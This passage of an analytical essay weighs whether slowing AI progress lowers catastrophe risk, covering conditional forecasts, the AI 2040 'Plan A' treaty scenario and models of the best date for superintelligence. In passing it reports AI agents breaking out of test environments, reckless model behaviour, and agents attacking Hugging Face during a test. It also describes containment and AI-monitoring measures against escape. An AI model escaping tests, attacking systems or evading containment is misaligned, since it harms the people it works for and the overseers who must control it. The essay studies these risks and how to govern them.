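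The choice of forecasters can matter as much as the speed of progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 12%. Neither forecast was conditional on a particular pace of progress. The experts' figure is nearly six times the superforecasters', a slightly larger ratio than the one between LEAP's forecasts for its rapid and slow worlds.

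### What a deliberate delay would do

Even if every number in LEAP's forecasts is right, they don't show that a government could cut the risk from 10% to 2% by slowing AI down. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* distinguishes P(A | B), the chance of A in worlds where B happens, from P(A | do(B)), the chance of A if someone makes B happen. Conditional forecasts give the first, but a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs the second.

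A correlation can be very different from a causal effect. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels of it are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but that doesn't show that taking vitamin D nearly halves the risk of death, because people who are already ill may get less sun.

Worlds with fast AI progress probably differ from slow ones in other ways too. In an invented example where delay has no effect, the risk is 12% in worlds where companies and countries are racing each other and 2% in worlds where developers are careful, whatever the speed of progress. Racing makes progress faster, so 60% of fast worlds have a race, compared with 20% of slow ones.

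risk in fast worlds = 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 2% = 8%

risk in slow worlds = 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%

A forecaster who understood this would correctly say that the risk is twice as high if progress is fast as if it is slow. But a law that slowed the racing companies without ending the race would leave the risk at 12%.

The forecasts can also err in the other direction, making slowing down look less useful than it is. Governments impose lockdowns when they expect an epidemic to kill many people, so a forecast of deaths may be higher if it assumes a lockdown, even if lockdowns save lives. Similarly, if progress slows because an AI disaster has frightened governments into acting, the slow-progress scenarios will include some of the most dangerous ones.

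LEAP's panelists gave a causal reason, that people need time to adapt, so part of the gap probably reflects how much they think extra time helps. We can't tell how large that part is.

A better question might get forecasters closer to a causal answer. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) lists several ways to get causal answers, including choosing at random, waiting for a natural experiment and controlling for other differences between the worlds. Forecasters can imagine the world's AI policy being chosen at random, even though nobody will choose it that way. An institute could ask them for the risk of catastrophe if a coin toss leads to a treaty limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train AI for the next five years, and for the risk if the coin lands the other way. Because the coin decides, whether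 the treaty is agreed would not depend on how dangerous the world already was.

The Delphi study *Prioritizing Risks from AI* compares a world where governments and companies carry on as they are with one where they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. People could choose to make these efforts, which makes the answers more useful for policy. But the comparison covers precautions in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of more time.

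### How wording changes small probabilities

People find it hard to put numbers on unlikely events, and the format of the question can affect their answers far more than the speed of AI progress does. Bouchard recounts that the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. When they gave odds in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

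An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the tournament's announcement, thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A smaller effect seems likely, but another commenter pointed out that even a thousandfold effect would count as "smaller". It is also unclear whether the odds format or the examples caused the effect.

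If LEAP's experts are even slightly prone to this, the absolute probabilities in its table are doubtful. The 0.08% for slow progress by 2030 is especially doubtful, since few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.08% and 0.01%.

The ratio between the forecasts for the two scenarios should be more reliable, because the experts answered for both in the same format. But people who see scenarios labelled "slow" and "rapid" may feel they should give clearly different numbers. The medians for 2050 and 2100 are also suspiciously round, and moving up from 1% or 2% to a larger round number can easily produce a fivefold gap. The institute could test whether seeing both scenarios widens the gap by showing half the panel only the slow scenario and the other half only the rapid one. Murphy told Bouchard that the panel already includes some experiments on wording.

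*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that such numbers may be only guesses, and that a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public. This is a strong objection to basing policy on LEAP's 10%, since nobody could explain why it isn't 3% or 30%. It applies less to the experts' shared view that speed is dangerous, because they gave a reason that people can examine without trusting the numbers.

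## Why extra time might, or might not, make AI safer

LEAP's panelists thought slower progress would lower the risk because people would have more time to adapt. People could adapt in several ways. Researchers might finish work that can't be hurried, more people might learn to do that work, and governments might pass laws and set up agencies. Each of these can fail for its own reasons, so an extra year might help a lot with one and not at all with another.

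### Research that can't be hurried

Some research has to happen in sequence. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this "serial depth" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey needs the one below it. If AI safety research is like this, 100 researchers would achieve more in ten years than 1,000 in one.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that it is. In comments under *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, he wrote that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, and that this problem doesn't seem to have a built-in clock. If he is right, society can wait for clear signs of trouble and then spend heavily. Another commenter replied that 50 Einsteins wouldn't have invented general relativity 50 times as fast. A third guessed at a rule for software projects:

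output = time × log(number of programmers)

By this rule, ten people working for two years do as much as 100 people working for one. The thread also describes a case where time has no special value, in which separate teams all look for the same breakthrough. If each team has a 5% chance of finding it in a year, ten teams working for one year have the same 40% chance of finding it as one team working for ten years.

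At least some safety work takes time because its steps must happen in order. For example, Anthropic could only learn whether newer models behaved less recklessly than Mythos 5 by training them and running the tests again. But serial depth was the point Ord was least sure of in his essay, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. On that evidence, the first few extra years would help much more than later ones.

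Early research also has to fit the systems that people eventually build. Ord calls this problem "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that it was the wrong kind, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Hanson, who is harsher, imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they worked.

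These are much weaker reasons to wait now than when Ord and Hanson gave them. Ord relied on a survey that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, and Hanson thought it was at least a century off. Researchers now have agents that break out of test environments, the kind of concrete system Hanson wanted to see first. These reasons still apply to superintelligence, since nobody knows how it will be built.

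A long wait could even make existing research less useful. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that current methods may be unusually safe. Today's models learn from human writing, so they have a good understanding of human values before developers train them to behave. If those methods stalled and developers turned to AI that learns from scratch by trying to win, much of what researchers know about today's models might not apply to the new systems.

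### More people who can do the work

Extra years also give a field time to grow. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting early on could well produce 100 hours of work later. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, a movement that has supported a lot of AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times their 2027 level in 2035, and six to 56 times that level in 2045.

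Having more safety researchers makes AI safer only if newcomers learn the work in time and experienced people are free to teach them. The number of people making AI more capable will grow too, and they may outpace the safety researchers. Ord also warns that very fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse, and that growth slows once the most interested people have joined.

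Hanson objects that money invested now will buy much more research later, when people understand the problem better. He sees no point in building a field long before anyone needs it, and distrusts calls for funding from people who would receive it. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* replies that talent doesn't grow the way invested money does, since keeping one researcher out of AI safety today doesn't produce two in ten years. It also predicts that plenty of money will arrive once the warning signs are obvious, so a donor who saves until then will add little.

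AI that can do research would strengthen Hanson's case for saving. A funder could rent 10,000 copies of a capable model, but can't hire 10,000 experienced safety researchers at any price. Forethought therefore expects money to accomplish much more if takeoff is slow enough for people to use such models for a while. If takeoff lasts only weeks, much of the saved money may go unspent.

### Laws, institutions and rivals

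Laws take years to write, and the agencies that enforce them need time to learn their job. Extra time helps only if people in power use it and their rules suit the AI that arrives. Forethought's examples of slow investments are outreach to high-school and college students, support for candidates running for state or junior national offices, and help for an AI safety field in China. Any of these could matter a great deal by 2035, but much less by the end of 2027.

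The writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks people would waste extra time. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him asking what anyone could have learned about making Mythos safe if AI development had paused in 2023. Tabarrok adds that safety has improved along with ability, because customers want AI they can control.

He is probably right that researchers would have learned little about Mythos without a similar model to study. But legislators don't need an advanced model to pay people to fix software flaws, and a shortage of fixes was a large part of this year's trouble. They might not have funded that work, since few voters named AI as a leading concern.

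Slowing down alone also gives rivals time to catch up. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a year-long pause in the US alone would probably end its lead. If the new leaders were less careful, the delay could raise the risk. Rivals could avoid this by slowing down together, but that is much harder to arrange.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They give the example of drug development, where AI may well find drugs faster but clinical trials take years. They want to know how to make testing faster, whereas many people on either side of the AI debate ignore the trials or think they settle the argument.

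If Kapoor and colleagues are right, society has more lead time than forecasts of AI's abilities suggest. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to stay safe. They would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence today.

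The backlog of unfixed software flaws supports their view, because people were the slow part. The summer's break-ins fit it less well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection.

### Years before strong AI and years with it

The value of an extra year depends heavily on whether it comes before or after strong AI exists. Beforehand, people can train researchers and write laws, but they can't test a safety method on the systems that worry them. Once those systems exist, people can watch how they fail, try repairs and use them to help with the research. Nearsightedness and Tabarrok's complaint are also much less of a problem by then.

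A later AGI date can leave people with less time to study automated AI researchers before superintelligence arrives. Suppose that in one future AI automates AI research at the start of 2030, and superintelligence follows four years later. In another, automation comes at the start of 2038 and superintelligence follows in six months. People in the second future have eight more years to prepare before automation, but an eighth as much time to study the automated researchers.

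Forethought instead expects later AGI to bring a slower takeoff. If each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, automating research will take longer, and so will getting from there to superintelligence. An early takeoff would probably come mainly from better software, which AI can improve quickly, while a later one would depend more on designing chips and building factories.

I expect this pattern to hold if AGI is late because the technical problems are hard. If governments delayed it instead, those problems are no harder, and chips may have accumulated in the meantime.

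A computing overhang is chip capacity that sits unused until software improves. Developers can then run the better software on all of those chips at once, so progress that would have taken years could happen suddenly.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed proposal for gaining years with strong AI is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course rather than predicting it. Co-author Thomas Larsen said in Axios' *First look* that development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

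Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for data centres too large to hide. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
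3. They move the chips to data centres that both countries can inspect. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and raise it together. Companies publish everything about their AI except the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and use it to work on alignment.

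During the pause, safety depends mainly on containment. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI from other companies and countries monitors for suspicious behaviour. Alexander puts this stage at about ten years, although the scenario seems to allow only about five before people hand some powers of government to AI they trust.

He hopes for tens of billions of researcher-years of work on alignment. That much work would help less if the research has to happen in sequence. If the commenter's rule for programmers also holds for researchers, ten billion of them would do only about three times as much in a year as 1,000 would, though AI researchers might also think faster than people.

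The authors don't recommend a much longer delay because they expect the deal to weaken. Alexander points out that New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could also train dangerous AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, though the authors think this would take more than a decade. Eventually, better chips and algorithms might let a university laboratory do the same. Waiting has other drawbacks, which Nick Bostrom tries to weigh in his timing model.

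The plan assumes that alignment is hard enough to justify the trouble of a deal, but easy enough to solve before the deal collapses. It also assumes that superintelligence is coming soon. The journalist Timothy Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds the scenario so implausible that he struggles to know where to start. Ramez Naam calls the plan a recipe for authoritarianism, and says he would first need to see a believable model in which software progress alone could cause runaway acceleration.

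Others doubt that the two governments would sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how each country could cripple the other's computing power, but not how they would settle a dispute before resorting to that. In one episode, the two presidents yell at each other over a new training method until they agree to ban it. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be better than the current situation, and invited people to propose something better.

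Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praises the scenario but doubts that the extra years would solve the problem. He expects people who work with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers, when the right answer is probably to stop. He prefers a complete shutdown, which the authors include as "Plan S" and concede might be better than Plan A. He thinks the main benefit of trying Plan A is that it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut everything down.

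### If the deal broke down

Tom Davidson of Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A, but thinks it would create an enormous computing overhang. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the deal would pause software progress from about 2030 while the world's computing power grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes takeoff about five times as fast:

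speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in computing power)

| Deal breaks down in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Takeoff is faster by | A takeoff of one year now lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 1 times | 1 times | One year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

These figures are rough, and nobody has measured anything close to the conditions in the last row. But even if the true speed-up were a tenth as large, a breakdown in 2040 would leave people about six days to respond.

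How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. If a normal takeoff would have been 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. If the risk would have been 10%, because a shortage of computing power would have kept takeoff slow, Plan A could cause the sudden takeoff it was meant to prevent.

One proposal is to make cheating ruinous. The US would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the other country kept authorizing them.

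Davidson mainly doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. If the US cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would then lose its own. To prevent quick rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Fear of retaliation, which prevents a first attack in nuclear deterrence, would here discourage the punishment that is supposed to enforce the deal, and a government that hesitated for a few days might act too late.

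A breakdown would also leave China in a stronger position than it has today, because Plan A lets it catch up in algorithms and nearly catch up in computing power. Davidson considers Chinese dominance a dire outcome, but he thinks the plan raises that risk by much less than it lowers the risk of an AI takeover.

He leans towards starting the other way round, by banning new chip factories and letting software improve slowly, which avoids the overhang. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and smaller models may reason in ways people can't read. His best argument is that governments could change course later, since they can always build more data centres but few would agree to demolish the ones they had. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post guessed that restricting computing power could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

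### Where effort does the most good

People who want to reduce the risk also have to decide which arrival date to prepare for. Forethought compares how much good the same effort would do, which it calls "leverage", if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separates efforts to make an AI takeover less likely from efforts to improve the future if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

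gain = (rise in the chance of avoiding takeover × value of the future without one) + (new chance of avoiding takeover × rise in that value)

Value runs from 0, for a future after an AI takeover, to 1, for the best achievable future. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% and a future without one is worth 0.20. Raising the chance to 81% and the value to 0.21 increases expected value by 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.81 × 0.01, or about 0.010. Four-fifths of that gain comes from improving the future without takeover, because its value started so far below 1.

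Two of the authors estimated the value of a future without a takeover:

| | Automation by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First author | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Second author | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both rated the 2035 scenario highest. For the 2027 scenario, they worried most about a few people taking control while institutions were unprepared. For the 2045 one, they thought authoritarian governments, especially China's, were more likely to shape the future. By their figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one.

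Someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 future should therefore focus on the 2027 future only if they could lower the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to. Funders probably can't, because it's hard to spend billions usefully in a hurry. For people trying to improve the future after a successful transition, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on the later dates, when a takeover is less likely to wipe out their work.

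None of this makes an early date desirable. Effort may do more good in the 2027 future partly because there is more risk to remove. The authors say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day, and much of the drop by 2045 reflects their view of China. They seem more confident that people should count both kinds of benefit than they are in any of the numbers.

### Whether to plan for the early date

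The leverage of preparing for a given arrival date has to be multiplied by the probability of that date. Suppose a funder thinks automation has a 10% chance of arriving around 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving around 2035. Given Forethought's estimates of value, preparing for 2027 is the better choice only if the same money would reduce takeover risk about 6.5 to 7.7 times as much as it would for 2035. If the probabilities were swapped, preparing for 2035 would need to be only three to four times as effective to be the better choice.

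In an interview quoted in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within 20. He prefers not to think in medians, and said that numbers like these matter most for decisions. A commenter there argued that people who are already convinced of the risk should prepare for AI arriving too soon for anyone else to react, because many reluctant funders will eventually pay for safety if it arrives slowly and with clear warning.

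Hanson called Christiano's numbers "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them, but he accepts the logic. If AI came in a single leap that was equally likely in any year, and the average wait was 200 years, there would be a 1-in-200 chance of it next year, which he thought high enough to justify acting. However, he doesn't expect a single leap. If progress consists of many small steps, the arrival date might vary by only about 10% around the average, and someone who expects a long wait can safely plan for one.

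Progress since then has looked more like steady growth than a leap, but it has been so fast that few forecasters would now share his expectation of a century or more. Advanced AI could also arrive earlier than forecast because the forecaster misjudged the speed of progress. Panels have often underestimated AI, so I think this is a stronger reason to prepare for the 10% date than the chance of a leap.

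Preparing early has a drawback. Hanson worries that if people raise the alarm far in advance, the public will have learned to ignore them by the time the danger is acute. This is less of a problem for work that is useful whenever AGI comes. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommends secure hardware, protection against pandemics and software that people can prove correct. He doesn't know whether superintelligence is near, but these would be worth having either way.

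Buterin suggests tying more drastic measures, such as a pause, to triggers instead of a date. People who disagree about AI could agree now on a list of events, such as unemployment above 25%, and commit to taking a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them happen. Sceptics could accept because they don't expect the triggers to occur, and worried people because they do. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have crossed earlier red lines with almost no hesitation.

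## Models of the best date to build superintelligence

Delaying superintelligence can do harm even if the delay makes AI safer. While people wait, some die of diseases that AI might have cured, and humanity stays exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats to its survival. Several researchers have used models to weigh these harms against the benefit of more safety research and calculate the best date to build superintelligence. Their answers range from "immediately" to "never", sometimes within a single paper.

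### Step risks and state risks

The models use a distinction between state risks and step risks from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk grows the longer humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, an asteroid could strike in any year, so two centuries of exposure are about twice as dangerous as one. A step risk comes from a single event, such as building the first superintelligence, and humanity faces it once, however long it has waited.

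A superintelligence that did what people wanted could probably end many state risks, for example by deflecting asteroids or helping to prevent wars. Waiting to build one gives researchers time to make the transition safer, but state risks accumulate in the meantime.

### A risk that falls by one point a year

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the two effects. Its author guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, researchers would need about 50 years to solve the problem.

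For other dangers, the paper uses estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. State risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add about 0.003 percentage points a year. New technologies other than AI are much more dangerous. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers, or about 8% in total. These are mostly step risks, but nobody knows when the steps will come. Spread evenly over the century, they add about 0.08 points a year, bringing the total for everything except AI to about 0.09.

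Humanity has to survive both kinds of danger:

chance of survival = (chance that nothing else strikes first) × (1 − AI risk at launch)

Call the present AI risk p, the amount that a year of research takes off it d, and the chance of some other catastrophe during that year h. Waiting a year improves the odds if

(1 − h) × (1 − p + d) > 1 − p

which simplifies to

d > h × (1 − p + d)

The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so waiting always helps when d is larger than h. If research lowers AI risk by one percentage point a year, delay lowers total risk as long as all other dangers add less than one point a year. The exact limit is higher at first. It is nearly two points when AI risk is 50%, because any future lost to another catastrophe already had an even chance of being lost to AI.

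On the paper's numbers, research lowers the risk about 11 times as fast as other dangers raise it. Lifland's figures also support delay, since they imply that the risk falls by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year. If research lowers the risk by only 0.1 points a year, delay still helps, but by much less. At that rate, and with AI risk at 50%, delay would do more harm than good if other dangers added more than about 0.2 points a year, a little over twice what Ord's estimates imply.

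The best date also depends heavily on how quickly the returns to research diminish. If each year of research removes 2% of the remaining risk, which is one percentage point in the first year and less after that, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 120 years, when the risk is down to about 4%. If the easy work runs out quickly, so that each year's gain is 10% smaller than the last, all future research together can remove only ten points. Waiting then stops being worthwhile after 25 to 30 years, with the risk still around 41%.

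The 50% and the one point a year are both the author's guesses, and the paper calls them very uncertain. It argues that estimates within a factor of ten are good enough because existential risks differ by orders of magnitude. That is true for state risks, where research has a 300-fold advantage, but it is less reassuring for the other new technologies, where a tenfold error would reduce the advantage to about twofold.

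*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also considers building superintelligence early so it can help with those technologies. This would leave less time for alignment research, so the author prefers to slow down the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

### Bostrom's model for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts a much larger harm from waiting, the deaths of about 170,000 people every day from ordinary causes. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal.

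The paper considers only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom had also planned to analyse the best date for humanity's long-term survival, but set that aside to limit the paper's length. He says the factors he left out are important.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, he expects medicine to keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching now would add years to the average life whenever (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

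When people can also wait, the best delay depends on how dangerous superintelligence is today and how fast research makes it safer:

best wait = (1 / r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the starting risk and r is the rate at which research lowers it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after it (1/1,400, or 0.07%). If the answer is negative, the best wait is zero.

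If the starting risk is 20% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105. The expression in square brackets is then 1.07, and its logarithm is 0.071. Dividing by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or about eight months. The risk at launch is still 18.6%.

The wait is so short because a year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die during that year. Four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss from waiting is also about two points. The break-even rule is nearly the same as in the 2022 paper, but the background danger is 2.5% a year instead of 0.09%.

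Bostrom then adds other things that people might care about. These are the best waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year:

| What the model counts | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life, all valued equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
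| The same, and life after superintelligence is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| The same, and each extra year of life is worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes people more willing to wait because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries they hope to gain, while a better life after launch makes them less willing. The starting risk affects the best launch date more than any of these preferences do.

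Very slow research progress favours launching early because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress also favours a short wait because the work is soon done. The longest waits come when the risk is very high and progress is fairly slow.

### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

Safety research will probably go faster once researchers have AGI to study and to help them. Bostrom therefore assumes that progress speeds up sharply when AGI arrives, then slows as the easier problems run out.

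In one of his scenarios, research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year during the ten years before AGI, which cuts the risk by 40% in total. After AGI, the annual rate is 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year. Those 16 months cut the remaining risk by 48%, more than the previous ten years did.

If people can't change when AGI arrives, the best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 20% and 1.3 years for a starting risk of 50%. If they can, the best plan at either risk is to build AGI at once instead of using the ten years, then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 95%, however, the model's best plan is to use all ten years.

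The recommendation to hurry depends on the assumption that the burst will happen. This is plausible, since developers learned a lot this year from systems that had misbehaved. But the pause works only if the developer can study AGI for a year without it escaping or leaking, and is in a position to wait that long.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, looks more closely at when to pause. The model covers the period between the Automated Coder and TED-AI (AI that matches top experts at nearly everything), which would last 18 months at full speed. In this model AI creates a state risk as well as a step risk, because every month that a dangerous system runs is another chance to lose control of it. Pausing for a month lowers the total danger if

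(protection gained in a month) × (danger still ahead) > (danger of running the current system for a month)

Early in the period, the left side is about 0.12 and the right side about 0.002, so a pause is clearly worth it. A 12-month pause at the start that moves the computing power for capability research to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good because the current system is so dangerous and so little danger remains ahead.

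A later pause can be better if stronger AI makes safety research more productive and older findings stop applying. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what people learned at the start no longer applies, the best pause starts in month nine. Even then, it only reduces the risk to about 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

This is closer to Bostrom's advice than it looks, because the 18 months start only once AI can do all the coding. Gan doesn't consider whether people should hurry to reach that point.

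The precise results also rest on guesses. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, as does the estimate Gan uses to calculate how much a month of research helps. Gan points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it achieves nothing, every month of pausing only adds danger. Gan also finds that if research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no regulatory rule can both keep the monthly danger below about 1.6% per company and delay AI by no more than a year.

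### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects most strongly to Bostrom's choice to consider only people now alive. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the interests of future people should weigh heavily in decisions today. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom can't escape responsibility for a reckless conclusion by calling it the result of one perspective, since he chose which perspective to publish first.

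He also doubts that the model describes what living people want. Many care about future generations, and he expects hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly said that people want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He noted that the paper discusses people's concern for their children, which favours a later date, but that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one.

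Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. No change to the formula would address this objection, because most people could still reject a date that maximises average lifespan.

The formula also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. If so, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each would also be acceptable under the 97% threshold. Many people would find such a launch monstrous, and many would think extinction worse than the same number of deaths spread over separate disasters, but the formula can't represent either belief.

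Bostrom warns against treating the results as policy advice, because nobody can simply set the date. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push research into military programmes, create a computing overhang or turn into a permanent ban. He worries less about the leading developer voluntarily giving up some of its lead, but that lead may be only a few months.

Competition could also push the date earlier than any of these models recommends. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms race to build AGI when the market is large enough, even though each can expect to lose from achieving it.

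### When future generations count

Economists have studied the related question of how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In his model, people should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. That value is about six in the US today and rises as people get richer.

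How long people should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer. If doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, at a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than about 1%, they shouldn't use the AI under either assumption.

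Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking for AI that makes everyone infinitely rich. These results use the faster loss of value:

| Effect of AI on deaths | Usual weight on the future | Much more weight on the future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Halves the death rate | 30.4% | 91.2% |

If AI only makes people richer, caring more about the future lowers the extinction risk they will accept, eventually to zero, because extinction would destroy so much. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. In Jones's calculation, every later generation lives longer and the population grows faster, which together make the future worth about 11 times as much.

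Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so the 91% is not a reason to hurry. Never using AI means giving up longer lives forever, while a 20-year delay would give up only 20 years of those benefits. If humanity could flourish for another million years, a one-year delay would lose a millionth of that future, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10,000 years. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until research has made AI safer.

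Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model by letting people pause for safety research and by allowing some economic growth without AI. Growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk, since people who turn AI down still get richer.

### What a delay would postpone

LEAP's panelists have forecast some of the benefits that people would have to wait for. In the panel's tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would happen if AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. These are the median expert's answers:

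| Outcome | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The median expert also expected advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Developing economies would gain much less. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would save many lives soon, because poverty and weak health systems are the main reasons these diseases still kill so many people.

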